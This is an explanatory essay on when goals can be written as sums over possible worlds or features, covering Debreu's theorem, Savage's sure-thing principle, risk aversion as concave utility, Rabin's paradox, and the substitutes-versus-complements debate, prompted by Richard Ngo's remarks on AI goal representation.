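# Additive Goals over Possible Worlds: Risk Aversion, Substitutes and Separability

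## What it means for a goal to be a sum over possible worlds

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. The standard method is to list the ways the world might turn out, called possible worlds, score how good the result would be in each, multiply each score by that world's probability, and add the results. A goal that works like this is additive over possible worlds. Each world contributes its own term, whose size does not depend on what happens in the other worlds.

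Many goals are not obviously sums over possible worlds. Someone who turns down a fair bet seems to care about how outcomes are spread across those worlds, and someone who wants butter only if there is bread cares about combinations. Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether such attitudes rule out a sum, and much of the argument is about what is being added.

### Worlds, outcomes and gambles

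Here, a possible world is one way things might turn out, complete in every respect that matters to the decision. Decision theorists often call it a state. A race between three horses has three possible worlds, one for each winner. Exactly one world is real, and the agent does not know which. An outcome is what the agent gets in a given world. A gamble, or act, assigns an outcome to each world, such as one outcome if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. An outcome's features are the things in it that the agent cares about, such as the amount of some good.

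Suppose a gamble on a fair coin pays in fruit, and either of two agents might own it. A stallholder sells apples at $1 and pears at $2 and cares only about her revenue. A cook makes fruit salads, each from one apple and one pear, and has no use for leftover fruit. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, so here it is the number of dollars for the stallholder and the number of salads for the cook.

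| World | Probability | Apples | Pears | Utility to the stallholder | Utility to the cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

The expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over worlds, of probability times the utility of the outcome there:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The stallholder's total is 3 + 7 = 10, and the cook's is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Each total has one term per row of the table.

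### Ngo's four kinds of decomposition, and two corrections

Rows are only one way to cut up a goal. Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety, needed a more general notion for an argument about which goals a highly intelligent AI would find simplest to represent. He calls a goal linearly decomposable if one can evaluate it by adding together evaluations of many separate subcomponents, and he lists four kinds:

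- over time, where the value of a history is the sum of the values of its moments;
- over space, where one can evaluate each volume of space separately (the amount of copper in the universe passes this test, while freedom and justice fail it, since a nanometre-wide cube holds no amount of either);
- over possible worlds, as in the rows of the table;
- over features, as in its columns of fruit.

Additivity can make a goal simpler to describe. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an agent who cares about ten logically independent yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a full record of the agent's desires may need a number for each combination. If the goal is additive, twenty numbers are enough, one for each answer to each question.

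Two of Ngo's remarks drew an objection. He wrote that a goal "might not be linearly decomposable over possible worlds due to risk-aversion". Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount of a good to a gamble with the same average amount. He also wrote that a goal decomposes over features "when features have fixed marginal utility, rather than being substitutes or complements". Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit of a good adds.

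A commenter on the post corrected both points, calling them nitpicks. The commenter said that risk aversion does not violate additive separability, though some rivals to expected utility, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, allow kinds of risk aversion that do. The commenter also said that perfect substitutes, goods that an agent will always trade for each other at one fixed rate, do have fixed marginal utility, so Ngo's contrast between the two cannot be right as stated. Whether these corrections succeed, and how much of Ngo's point survives them, depends on exactly when a goal can be written as a sum.

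### Hunting for a flat

Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between two flats. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month; flat B is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. The flat hunter scores A at +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, for a total of −2. B gets −2, +3 and −1, for a total of 0, so B ranks higher. If the hunter then adds commute length and how late one can get up to the list, with +1 each for A and −1 each for B, A scores 0 and B scores −2, so A ranks higher. The second list is wrong because it counts location three times. Adding up pros and cons makes sense only if the items are independent of one another in some sense, and it is difficult to say which.

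The items on the list need to be independent in the agent's preferences, but they can be statistically correlated. Location and cost are separate items even though central flats tend to be expensive. Suppose the hunter cares only about size, location and cost. If two flats agree in size and location but one costs £400 and the other £500, the hunter will presumably prefer the cheaper one, whatever their shared size and location. Preferences are weakly separable if this holds for every item, so that the ranking of two options that differ in only one component never depends on the components they share.

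Even this modest condition can fail. One of the textbook's exercises describes someone who cares how much pleasure each of four friends gets and wants the amounts to be equal. This person prefers (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8) and (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether they prefer the last friend to get 2 or 8 depends on what the other three get, so no fixed score for the last friend's pleasure can represent their preferences.

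Weak separability is still not enough for a sum. Suppose the hunter prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach when both flats cost £500, but has the opposite preference when both cost £400. Weak separability allows this, because the flats in each pair differ in two components. A sum rules it out, because two flats with the same cost get the same score for cost, which cancels from the comparison, so their ranking must be the same at either price. The hunter's preferences are not strongly separable, since strong separability requires that the ranking of options never depend on the components they share, however many components differ.

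The definition applies to anything with parts, not only to flats and their features. In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) applies it to baskets of groceries, sandwiches, and whole worlds divided into a past and a future. In each case, some of the parts are separable from the rest if the ranking of those parts agrees with the ranking of the wholes, however one fills in the rest. He also notes that a sum always implies separability, because shared terms cancel.

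### Debreu's theorem

The surprising part is the converse. Gérard Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved a theorem that usually carries the date 1960, when the paper appeared in print. Suppose that an agent's preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Suppose also that at least three components matter to the agent, and that a technical condition holds. Then the preferences are strongly separable if and only if they have an additive representation. That is, there are functions V₁, …, Vₙ, one for each component, such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the sum

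V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

is greater for the first. The agent need not do any adding. A pattern in the choices guarantees that some set of scores would reproduce them.

The technical condition concerns smoothness. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) generalises the version in which each component varies over a connected range, meaning one without gaps, and preferences are continuous, meaning that tiny changes in an option do not make it jump in the ranking. Rent moves in steps of a penny, which is close enough to a range without gaps.

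Three components are required because, with only two, strong separability is the same as weak separability. Options that share one component can then differ only in the other, so the condition doesn't constrain trade-offs between the two. The following scores, for a hunter who cares only about size and location, show the gap this leaves.

| | Suburb | Town | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3 | 4 |
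| Medium | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Large | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so a bigger flat is always better and so is a more central one, and the preferences are separable in both senses. But no scores for size and location can add up to these preferences. The hunter prefers a small flat in town (3) to a medium one in the suburbs (2), so in a sum the step from suburb to town would have to add more than the step from small to medium. The hunter also prefers a medium flat in the centre (8) to a large one in town (7), so the step from town to centre would have to add more than the step from medium to large. Together, these conditions imply that a small central flat is better than a large suburban one, but the hunter prefers the large suburban flat (6) to the small central one (4).

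Double cancellation, the extra condition that two components need, forbids exactly this. It requires that if (A₁, B₁) is at least as good as (A₂, B₂), and (A₂, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₁), then (A₁, B₃) is at least as good as (A₃, B₂).

A third component makes the condition unnecessary, because the hunter can measure the steps against it. Suppose rent matters too, all the flats so far cost £600, and a flat in town at £500 is exactly as good as one of the same size in the centre at £600. If the hunter's preferences are strongly separable, the argument goes as follows.

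1. A small central flat at £600 is as good as a small one in town at £500. That in turn beats a medium suburban one at £500, since small-in-town beats medium-in-suburb at any shared rent.
2. A medium flat in town at £500 is as good as a medium central one at £600, which beats a large one in town at £600.
3. The first and last flats in step 2 are both in town, so their ranking must stay the same if both move to the suburbs. A medium suburban flat at £500 therefore beats a large suburban one at £600.
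4. By steps 1 and 3, the small central flat at £600 beats the large suburban one at £600.

The preferences in the table are therefore impossible for this hunter. The argument relies on a rent that exactly makes up for the move from centre to town, and the technical condition helps to ensure that one exists. If rents came only in steps of £300, there might be no such rent, and the argument would not work.

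### From flats to worlds

The theorem applies to gambles when the components are worlds. Strong separability then becomes the sure-thing principle, under which worlds where two gambles give the same outcome must not affect the choice between them. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), illustrate it with bets on the three-horse race. One bet pays $3, $0 or $7, depending on whether the first, second or third horse wins, and another pays $3, $1 or $5. Someone who prefers the first bet should still prefer it if both bets pay $4 instead of $3 when the first horse wins. Strong separability and the sure-thing principle are mathematically identical, but the statistician Leonard Savage, who formulated the principle between 1950 and 1952, probably did not draw on the older version that economists had worked out for consumer goods.

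The principle constrains trade-offs between worlds only when there are at least three. A single coin toss has only two, so it is a poor test of the principle, for the same reason that two attributes were too few for the flat-hunter.

Additivity over worlds is also a weaker property than expected utility. An additive goal can use a different scoring function for each world, whereas expected utility uses the same utility function in every world, weighted by that world's probability. A farmer might value a tank of water far more in a world with drought than in one with rain. If outcomes are described only by how much water she has, her goal can be additive over worlds even though no single utility function for water represents it. Fishburn and Wakker show that additivity does imply expected utility when probabilities are given and the agent cares only about which outcomes a gamble yields and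 with what probabilities. The agent is then indifferent to swapping the outcomes of two equally likely worlds, so the scoring functions for those worlds must be the same, apart from a constant.

Calling a goal "additive" therefore means little without saying what it is additive over. The stallholder's goal is additive over worlds (3 + 7 = 10) and also over features, since her apples are worth $4 on average and her pears $6, which again makes 10. The cook's goal is additive over worlds only. She has four apples whichever way the coin lands. A fifth would add nothing on heads, where she has one pear, but would add a salad on tails, where she has five pears, so she can't score apples separately from pears. Ngo's remark about risk aversion concerns the rows of the table and his remark about substitutes concerns the columns, so an answer to one need not settle the other.

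A goal can also be a sum over features without being a sum over worlds. Suppose a second stallholder has the same prices but counts only the amount of each fruit that she will have however the coin lands. She values the gamble at $6, which is $4 for four apples plus $2 for one pear. Her goal is not a sum over worlds because the value of a second pear on heads depends on what tails brings. That pear is worth $2 to her as things stand, but it would be worth nothing if tails also brought only one.

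## A coin flip for $100 and a risk-averse agent whose goal still adds up

Suppose an agent cares only about money and gets utility √x from x dollars. She can take $50 for certain or a fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip also pays $50 on average.

| Option | Contribution of heads | Contribution of tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 × √100 = 5 | 0.5 × √0 = 0 | 5 |
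| Sure $50 | 0.5 × √50 ≈ 3.536 | 0.5 × √50 ≈ 3.536 | 7.07 |

She takes the $50. She would even take $26, because a sure $25 has a utility of 5, which makes it as good to her as the flip. This makes her risk-averse in the neutral sense used in Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, which leaves open why she prefers the sure amount. Yet each total in the table is the sum of one term for heads and one for tails.

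A coin flip has too few possible worlds to test separability. Suppose instead that the agent draws a ball from a bag of three, one red, one white and one blue, and that both of her options pay the same amount, z, if the ball is blue.

| Option | Red | White | Blue | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $0 | z | 10 + 0 + √z |
| Second | $36 | $36 | z | 6 + 6 + √z |

Each world has a probability of 1/3, which scales both sums equally. She takes the second option for every z because 12 is greater than 10, although that option pays about $9.33 less on average. If z is $36, the second option has no risk. If z is zero, either option could leave her with nothing, and if z is $1 million, either could make her rich, but her choice is the same in all three cases. Someone who valued certainty for its own sake might take the second option only when z is $36, and that person's goal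 would not be a sum over worlds.

### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of risk aversion often mix up three claims about how an agent values gambles:

- Value is linear in probability. If the agent gets either $100 or nothing, raising the chance of $100 by ten percentage points adds 1 to her total, whether the chance goes from 10% to 20% or from 80% to 90%.
- Value is additive over worlds. What she gets on red contributes the same amount whatever she would have got on white or blue.
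- Value is linear in money, so that every extra dollar adds the same amount of utility.

The first two are true of this agent, but her utility is not linear in money, since the first $50 adds 7.07 and the next $50 adds only 2.93. Her risk aversion consists entirely of that difference. So Ngo's remark that risk aversion may stop a goal from decomposing over possible worlds is wrong about her, and the commenter who corrected him was right. The curve in her utility can still stop her goal from being additive over the features of a single world, if her money there comes from several sources.

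### Risk aversion as a curve

For an agent who maximises expected utility with one utility function for all worlds, being risk-averse and having a utility function that bends downwards amount to the same thing. A function u is concave if, for any two amounts x and y and any α between 0 and 1,

u(αx + (1 − α)y) ≥ αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y).

If α is the probability of getting x, and y is the alternative, then the left side is the utility of getting the gamble's average payoff for certain, and the right side is the gamble's expected utility. So a utility function is concave exactly when the agent never prefers a gamble between two amounts to getting its average payoff for certain. On a graph of √x, the straight line from the point for $0 to the point for $100 has a height of 5 at $50, while the curve has a height of 7.07.

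The same holds for gambles with more than two outcomes, by an inequality that Johan Jensen published in 1906. If u is concave, replacing any two outcomes with their probability-weighted average never lowers the expected utility. Repeating this step until one amount is left turns the gamble into its average, so the average is at least as good as the gamble. A straight line also satisfies the definition, as the borderline case in which the agent is indifferent between a gamble and its average.

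A curved utility function can have an ordinary explanation. Buchak imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, so a second $50 does much less for her than the first. But philosophers disagree about whether the curve has to describe how much the agent values the money. On what Buchak calls the realistic picture, utility measures how strongly the agent values things, which one could in principle find out without looking at her choices among gambles. On the constructivist picture, which uses the same mathematics, utility is just whatever quantity the agent's choices maximise on average.

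### Two principles that yield the sum

Savage introduced his sure-thing principle with a businessman who is considering whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage left this reasoning informal and used it to motivate several formal postulates. Decision theorists now usually use the name for his second postulate, P2, which is strong separability over worlds. In the example with the three balls, this rule keeps z from affecting the choice.

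Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to the businessman's rule of case-by-case reasoning. With two cases, the rule follows from P2 in a few steps. Suppose that buying is better than not buying if the Democrat wins, with the result under a Republican held fixed, and likewise with the parties swapped. By P2, the first preference still holds when the fixed result is the one he gets from having bought, so buying in both cases beats buying only if the Republican wins. By the same reasoning, buying only if the Republican wins beats not buying at all. By transitivity, he should buy. With at least three worlds, Debreu's theorem uses P2 to represent the preferences as a sum over worlds.

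The independence axiom is another route to expected utility. It concerns lotteries, which specify the probability of each outcome but not the worlds in which it occurs. If lottery P is at least as good as lottery P′, the axiom requires that a 30% chance of P and a 70% chance of Q be at least as good as a 30% chance of P′ and a 70% chance of Q. The same must hold for any other probability above zero and any Q. So if P and P′ are equally good, swapping one for the other inside a larger lottery makes it neither better nor worse. The agent whose utility is √x shows how a sum follows from this.

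1. Take $100 as the best outcome and $0 as the worst. For every amount in between, some chance of $100 (and otherwise nothing) is exactly as good to her as having that amount for certain. For $36, the chance is 60%.
2. Offer her a lottery with equal chances of $36 and $100. By independence, she can swap the $36 for a 60% chance of $100, and the lottery will be just as good.
3. She now has a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80% chance of $100, and otherwise gets nothing.
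4. Any other lottery between these limits reduces to a chance of $100 in the same way, and she prefers whichever lottery gives the greater chance.

The chance in step 3 is an expected utility, where the utility of each amount is defined as the chance of $100 that is as good as that amount. In her case this is √x/10, which is the original function on a different scale. The argument doesn't require $50 to be as good as a 50% chance of $100, because independence restricts how she combines the chances but not the shape of her utility curve.

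Fishburn and Wakker show that independence and the sure-thing principle are equivalent for an agent who cares only about lotteries. They trace the main argument for both to the book on game theory by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who observed that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive, so one cannot complement the other. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but someone who gets a left shoe on heads and a right shoe on tails never ends up with a pair, because the coin lands only one way. The economist Paul Samuelson was unsure about the axiom until 1950, when "much brooding" over the words "mutually-exclusive" convinced him.

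This is a good argument that outcomes in different worlds can't interact the way goods in a shopping basket do. It's less clear that it rules out caring about the gamble as a whole. Someone who wants a guarantee cares about how the possible results are spread. She doesn't suppose that money on heads will combine with money on tails, and the fact that only one result will happen doesn't show that she is wrong to care about the spread. Maurice Allais raised this kind of objection with a set of gambles he presented at a conference in Paris in 1952.

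### When utility differs from world to world

The sure-thing principle also allows the utility function to change from one world to another, as it does for the farmer who values water more in a drought. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, studied what decision theory can still establish without assuming anything stronger than this principle. Their agent can rank all gambles, always wants more money in any world that matters to her, and has continuous preferences. They proved that she satisfies the sure-thing principle exactly when her goal is additive, meaning that however one divides the worlds into finitely many events, the value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its parts. Debreu had proved this for a finite number of worlds, and they extended it to infinitely many.

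An additive goal of this kind no longer reveals what the agent's probabilities are. Suppose the farmer values a gamble that yields x litres of water in a drought and y litres in rain at

½ × 3√x + ½ × √y.

This looks like the goal of someone who thinks drought and rain are equally likely and that water has three times the utility in a drought. But ¾√x + ¼√y is half as large for every gamble, so it gives the same ranking. It looks like the goal of someone who values water equally in both worlds and thinks drought is three times as likely as rain. These two people would make the same choices between such gambles, since only the product of probability and utility affects what they choose. So a goal can be additive over worlds even if there is no fact about which probabilities it is linear in.

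The farmer can still learn from evidence. If she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a drought as before rain, she should double the drought term, and both versions of the formula again give the same preferences. Wakker and Zank think this suggests that the sure-thing principle is central to Bayesian updating and that prior probabilities are merely convenient.

But risk aversion and concavity no longer match when the utility of money depends on the world. Xie, Wu and Zou (2026), in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, note that a given sum may have a different utility to someone after a permanent injury, and that a risk-averse person may therefore turn down full insurance at a fair price (one equal to the average payout). Suppose a woman has an even chance of being injured. She will have $100 if healthy and nothing if injured, and fair insurance lets her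 move money between the two worlds, dollar for dollar. Her utility is 2√x if healthy and √x if injured. Full insurance gives her $50 in each world and an expected utility of 10.61. If she buys less insurance, so that she has $80 if healthy and $20 if injured, her expected utility rises to 11.18. She therefore prefers this gamble to a sure $50, which is its average, even though her utility is concave in both worlds and her goal is still a sum over them.

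More money is better in either world, but whether an umbrella is better than a pair of sunglasses could depend on the weather. Savage's third postulate, P3, forbids this by requiring that if one outcome is better than another, it be better in every event that has any chance of happening. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that an agent can violate P3 and still satisfy P2, so a goal can be a sum over worlds even if the ranking of outcomes differs between them.

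Some attitudes to risk do require the utility function to be the same in every world. Wakker and Zank consider constant risk aversion, which means that if a gamble and a sure amount are equally good, they remain so after adding the same sum to the sure amount and to every outcome of the gamble. An agent with an additive goal can have this attitude only if she maximises expected utility with the same function in every world, and that function must be exponential or linear. The agent with √x does not have it, because the same risk bothers her less as she gets richer. A flip for $100 or nothing is worth a sure $25 to her, but if she first receives $100, the flip becomes one between $200 and $100, which is worth about $145.71 to her rather than the $125 that constant risk aversion would require.

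### What follows from refusing small bets

Many people would refuse a fair coin flip in which they lose $100 on tails and gain $110 on heads. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that if an agent with a concave utility function for wealth would refuse this flip at every level of wealth, she must, absurdly, also refuse any fair flip in which she could lose $1,000, however much she could win.

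To see why, take as the unit of utility whatever she would lose by losing $100 from her present wealth.

1. She refuses the flip, so gaining $110 is worth at most 1 unit to her.
2. If she were $110 richer, she would refuse it again. So a second $110 is worth no more than the last $100 of the first $110. Since her utility is concave, that last $100 accounts for at most 100/110 of the value of the whole, so the second $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
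3. By the same reasoning, a third $110 is worth at most (10/11)² units, and so on. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, so no prize, however large, is worth more than 11 units.
4. On the way down, the first $100 that she loses costs her 1 unit, and the second costs at least as much because of concavity. If she were $200 poorer, she would still refuse the flip. So losing a third $100 would cost her at least as much as she would get from $110 at that point, which would restore the second $100 and a tenth of the first. The third $100 therefore costs at least 1.1 units.
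5. In the same way, each $100 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the one two steps before it. Losing $1,000 costs at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2 units.

A loss of 12.2 units outweighs a gain of 11, so she must refuse, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

Because the stakes are so small, the initial refusal implies a sharply curved utility function, even though it looks harmless. In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) consider a coin flip that either loses $10 or gains $11. If an agent with concave utility refuses this bet at every level of wealth, the utility of an extra dollar must fall by at least one eleventh with every $21 she gains. If she became $2,100 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a thirteen-thousandth of what it is worth to her now.

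The curve √x is much less steep. If x is her total wealth, the agent refuses the flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 only when she has less than $551.25. With $20,000, she values the flip at $4.86, which is 14 cents below its average payoff of $5. Her utility function makes her cautious when the stakes are a large part of her wealth and almost indifferent to risk when they are a small part.

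### Is the premise true?

Rabin's theorem is mathematics, so the dispute has been about whether anyone's preferences satisfy its premise and what to conclude if they do. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, argues that the premise is doubtful for a single person at a single time. Whether he satisfies it depends on what his present preferences imply about cases in which he is richer or poorer than he is. He might well refuse to risk $100 to win $110 as things are, but he says he would take the bet if he had another $100,000. If so, the theorem does not apply to him.

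Some versions of the theorem have a weaker premise. If an agent would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must also refuse a flip between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670. Armendt replies that such a wide range of wealth probably also includes levels at which, by his present preferences, he would accept the small bet. He claims only that the theorem is a weaker objection to expected utility, as a theory of individual rational choice, than it seems, and not that concave utility explains all risk aversion.

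There is some evidence against his reply. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe an experiment, published by James Cox and others in 2013, in which 41 German students chose between a sure amount and a fair coin flip that would leave them with either €110 more or €100 less. The six sure amounts ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and a casino arrangement gave the students a small chance of playing for real. Most students refused the flip at every amount. Two groups of students in India were similarly cautious with smaller sums in rupees. So at least some people seem to be as cautious about small bets as the premise requires, over a wide range of amounts. But the students may have thought of the sure amount as already theirs, and of the flip as a chance of losing some of it.

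### Gains and losses instead of wealth

These refusals are easy to explain if people evaluate changes from some starting point rather than their total wealth. Rabin suspected loss aversion, giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Suppose each dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained, and utility is otherwise a straight line. The flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 is then worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45, so the agent refuses it at every level of wealth. But she would risk $1,000 on a coin flip to win any amount above $2,000, which is not absurd. As long as her starting point stays the same, her goal is still a sum with one term for heads and one for tails.

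Economists have disagreed about what to call such an agent. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj's reply that Rabin's problem affects the expected utility of wealth but not the expected utility of income. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard the utility of income as another name for dependence on a starting point, and so as a departure from expected utility. Under either name, each world contributes separately to the total. The disagreement is about whether the outcome in that world is a level of wealth or a change in it.

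Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested the explanation on 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% of whom refused a flip between losing €10 and gaining €11. The students later faced two choices that differed only in how the researchers described them. In one, they would receive an extra €11 and could then stop there or take a flip between losing €10 and gaining €11. In the other, they would receive an extra €1 and choose between a sure €10 and a flip for €21 or nothing. Either way, playing safe would leave them €11 better off, and the flip would leave them €22 or €1 better off. The researchers adjusted the odds slightly for each student to cancel out any difference in how that student weighed the chances of gains and losses. When the flip involved a possible loss, 78% played safe, compared with 62% when it didn't.

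Someone who cares only about final wealth would choose the same way both times, so the difference is evidence that the starting point matters. But the difference was only 16 percentage points in a fairly small sample, and a majority still chose the safe option when no loss was involved. Loss aversion probably explains some, but not all, of the caution in this experiment.

Whether a rational agent should care about starting points is a separate question. A change of wording can often lead people to adopt a different one, and Armendt does not defend this. He argues that some ways of choosing a starting point are irrational, but that this does not make it irrational to treat gains and losses differently, since any strategy has to start from somewhere.

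The other way to explain the refusals is to give up the sum over worlds, as Buchak does in a theory she motivates with Rabin's result. An agent who gives the winning side of a fair coin less than 10/21 of the total weight will refuse to risk $10 to win $11, even if her utility is linear in money. But William Neilson suggested in 2001 that one could raise the chance of winning until it gets exactly half the weight, then offer her the bet again. In the Rotterdam experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that this took a 63% chance of winning on average, and 74% of the students still refused. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so having a goal that isn't a sum is not enough for an agent to avoid absurd caution about large bets.

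## Two goods in one world, as substitutes or complements

Now suppose an agent will get x apples and y pears for certain. For the stallholder, who sells apples at $1 and pears at $2, utility is x + 2y. For the cook, who needs one of each per salad, it is min(x, y), the smaller of the two amounts. The table compares these utility functions with three others. "Additive" in the table means additive over the two fruits.

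| Utility | Additive as written? | Additive after rescaling? | Fixed marginal utilities? | Perfect substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2y | Yes | Yes | Yes, 1 and 2 | Yes |
| √x + √y | Yes | Yes | No, both fall | No |
| √(x + 2y) | No | Yes, by squaring | No, both fall, and each depends on the other good | Yes |
| xy | No | Yes, by taking logarithms | No, each equals the amount of the other good | No |
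| min(x, y) | No | No | No, each is either 1 or 0 | No |

Rescaling means applying an increasing function, such as squaring (for positive numbers) or taking logarithms, to every utility. It never changes which of two bundles has the higher utility, so it doesn't affect any choice between bundles that the agent would get for certain. For example, if each extra dollar mattered less to the stallholder than the one before, her utility might be the square root of her revenue, √(x + 2y). She would still rank all bundles of fruit by their revenue.

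An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who cares only about wealth and height, and whose utility is the product of the two. These preferences have an additive representation as long as both amounts are positive, because taking logarithms turns the product xy into ln x + ln y. If either amount can be zero, there is no additive representation. For example, an agent whose utility is the number of apples times the number of pears values extra apples only if she has some pears.

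The cook has the same problem at every amount, since whether another apple is worth anything to her depends on how many pears she has. No rescaling can remove this dependence, because an apple that adds no value will still add none after rescaling.

It can be hard to tell from a function's formula whether some rescaling would make it additive. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives the example 1 + x + y + xy, which seems to mix the two goods but equals (1 + x)(1 + y), so its logarithm is a sum. No rescaling makes x + y + xy² additive. If x counts apples and y counts pears, this utility makes one apple and one pear as good as three apples (both score 3), and three apples and two pears as good as eight apples and one pear (both score 17). Double cancellation, which additivity requires when there are two components, would then make one apple and two pears as good as eight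 apples, but they score 7 and 8.

### Fixed and falling marginal utility

If every apple adds 1 and every pear adds 2, whatever else the agent has, her utility from x apples and y pears is x + 2y plus a constant. Fixed marginal utilities therefore imply additivity, but utility can be additive without them. With √x + √y, the first apple adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41, however many pears the agent has. Additivity requires only that each good's marginal utility not depend on the amount of the other good, however steeply it falls as the amount of the good itself increases.

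We can test whether an agent's utility is a sum of her utilities for apples and pears by comparing how much utility nine apples add when she has no fruit with how much they add when she has eight pears.

| Utility | Added by nine apples, with no pears | Added by nine apples, with eight pears |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2y | 9 | 9 |
| √x + √y | 3 | 3 |
| √(x + 2y) | 3 | 1 |
| xy | 0 | 72 |
| min(x, y) | 0 | 8 |

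The apples add the same amount with or without the pears only for the two functions that are additive as written. When the utility is √(x + 2y), having eight pears reduces what the apples add from 3 to 1, because the pears have already brought in $16. Such goods are utility substitutes, which means each adds less utility the more there is of the other. With xy and min(x, y), the goods are utility complements, and each adds more utility the more there is of the other.

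### Two meanings of "substitutes"

This sense of "substitutes" concerns how much utility a good adds. The other sense concerns only the rate at which the agent would trade one good for the other. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that are equally good to her. If her utility is √x + √y, one curve runs through nine apples and nine pears, sixteen and four, twenty-five and one, and thirty-six and none, which all score 6. Starting with nine of each, she would give up five pears for seven more apples, but she would want nine apples for the next three pears and eleven for the last one. The stallholder would always accept two apples for a pear, so her indifference curves are straight lines, which makes apples and pears perfect substitutes for her. This remains true if her utility is the square root of her revenue.

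Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, treat this kind of substitution as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the goods are perfect substitutes and the indifference curves are straight lines. At the other, the cook's indifference curves have a right angle, because she needs the goods in a fixed proportion and no number of apples would make up for a missing pear. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one good replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two goods as the agent moves along an indifference curve, divided by the percentage change in the rate at which she would trade them. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for the cook. For xy it is 1, and for √x + √y it is 2, since a 1% increase in the ratio of apples to pears raises the number of apples the agent wants for a pear by about 0.5%.

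An additive goal can have any elasticity above zero. For example, −1/x − 1/y is a sum with an elasticity of ½, so an agent with this goal is quite reluctant to replace pears with apples. Using higher powers of x and y in the denominators lowers the elasticity and brings the goal as close as we like to the cook's preferences, while keeping it a sum. We can therefore infer very little about whether an agent's goal is additive over two goods from how readily she would swap them.

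### Why economists changed the definition

The economists Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto defined complementary and competing goods by their effect on each other's marginal utility. Pareto also argued that people's choices reveal only how they rank bundles, so numbering successively better positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 describes the same behaviour. Hicks and Allen pointed out that these two ideas are inconsistent, because rescaling utility can change the result of the Edgeworth–Pareto test.

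The stallholder's case shows how badly the test can fail. If her utility is x + 2y, nine apples add 9 with or without the eight pears. If it is √(x + 2y), they add 3 without the pears and 1 with them. If it is (x + 2y)², they add 81 without the pears and 369 with them. So her apples and pears are independent, utility substitutes or utility complements, depending on which of the three utility functions we use to represent the same ranking.

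A formula in a footnote to the article explains why. Let φ(x, y) be a utility function, and let F be an increasing function that rescales it. Write φₓ and φᵧ for the marginal utilities of the two goods and φₓᵧ for the cross-effect, which is how fast the marginal utility of one good rises as the agent gets more of the other. After rescaling, the cross-effect is

F′(φ) × φₓᵧ + F″(φ) × φₓ × φᵧ.

Since F always increases, F′ is positive, and the first term has the same sign as the original cross-effect. If both goods are desirable, the second term is positive when F bends upwards, as squaring does, and negative when F bends downwards, as the square root does. Either term may be larger, so in general the total can be positive or negative, depending on F.

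Requiring utility to be additive wherever possible fixes its scale, except for the unit and the zero point. If φ is a sum, its cross-effect is zero, so F(φ) is also a sum only if F″ is zero everywhere, which makes F linear. Bergstrom gives essentially this argument for the uniqueness of additive representations, and Schwarz's textbook suggests that this uniqueness might answer economists who think that utility numbers are arbitrary beyond the ranking. But the Edgeworth–Pareto test can't use an additive scale to find out whether two goods are independent, because the scale makes them independent by construction.

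The scale has to come from somewhere else. One possible source is degrees of desire, which Weirich takes utility to measure, rather than defining it by preferences. On that view, it can be true or false that having pears makes apples less desirable, even if no choice between sure bundles would reveal which. Choices between gambles are another possible source.

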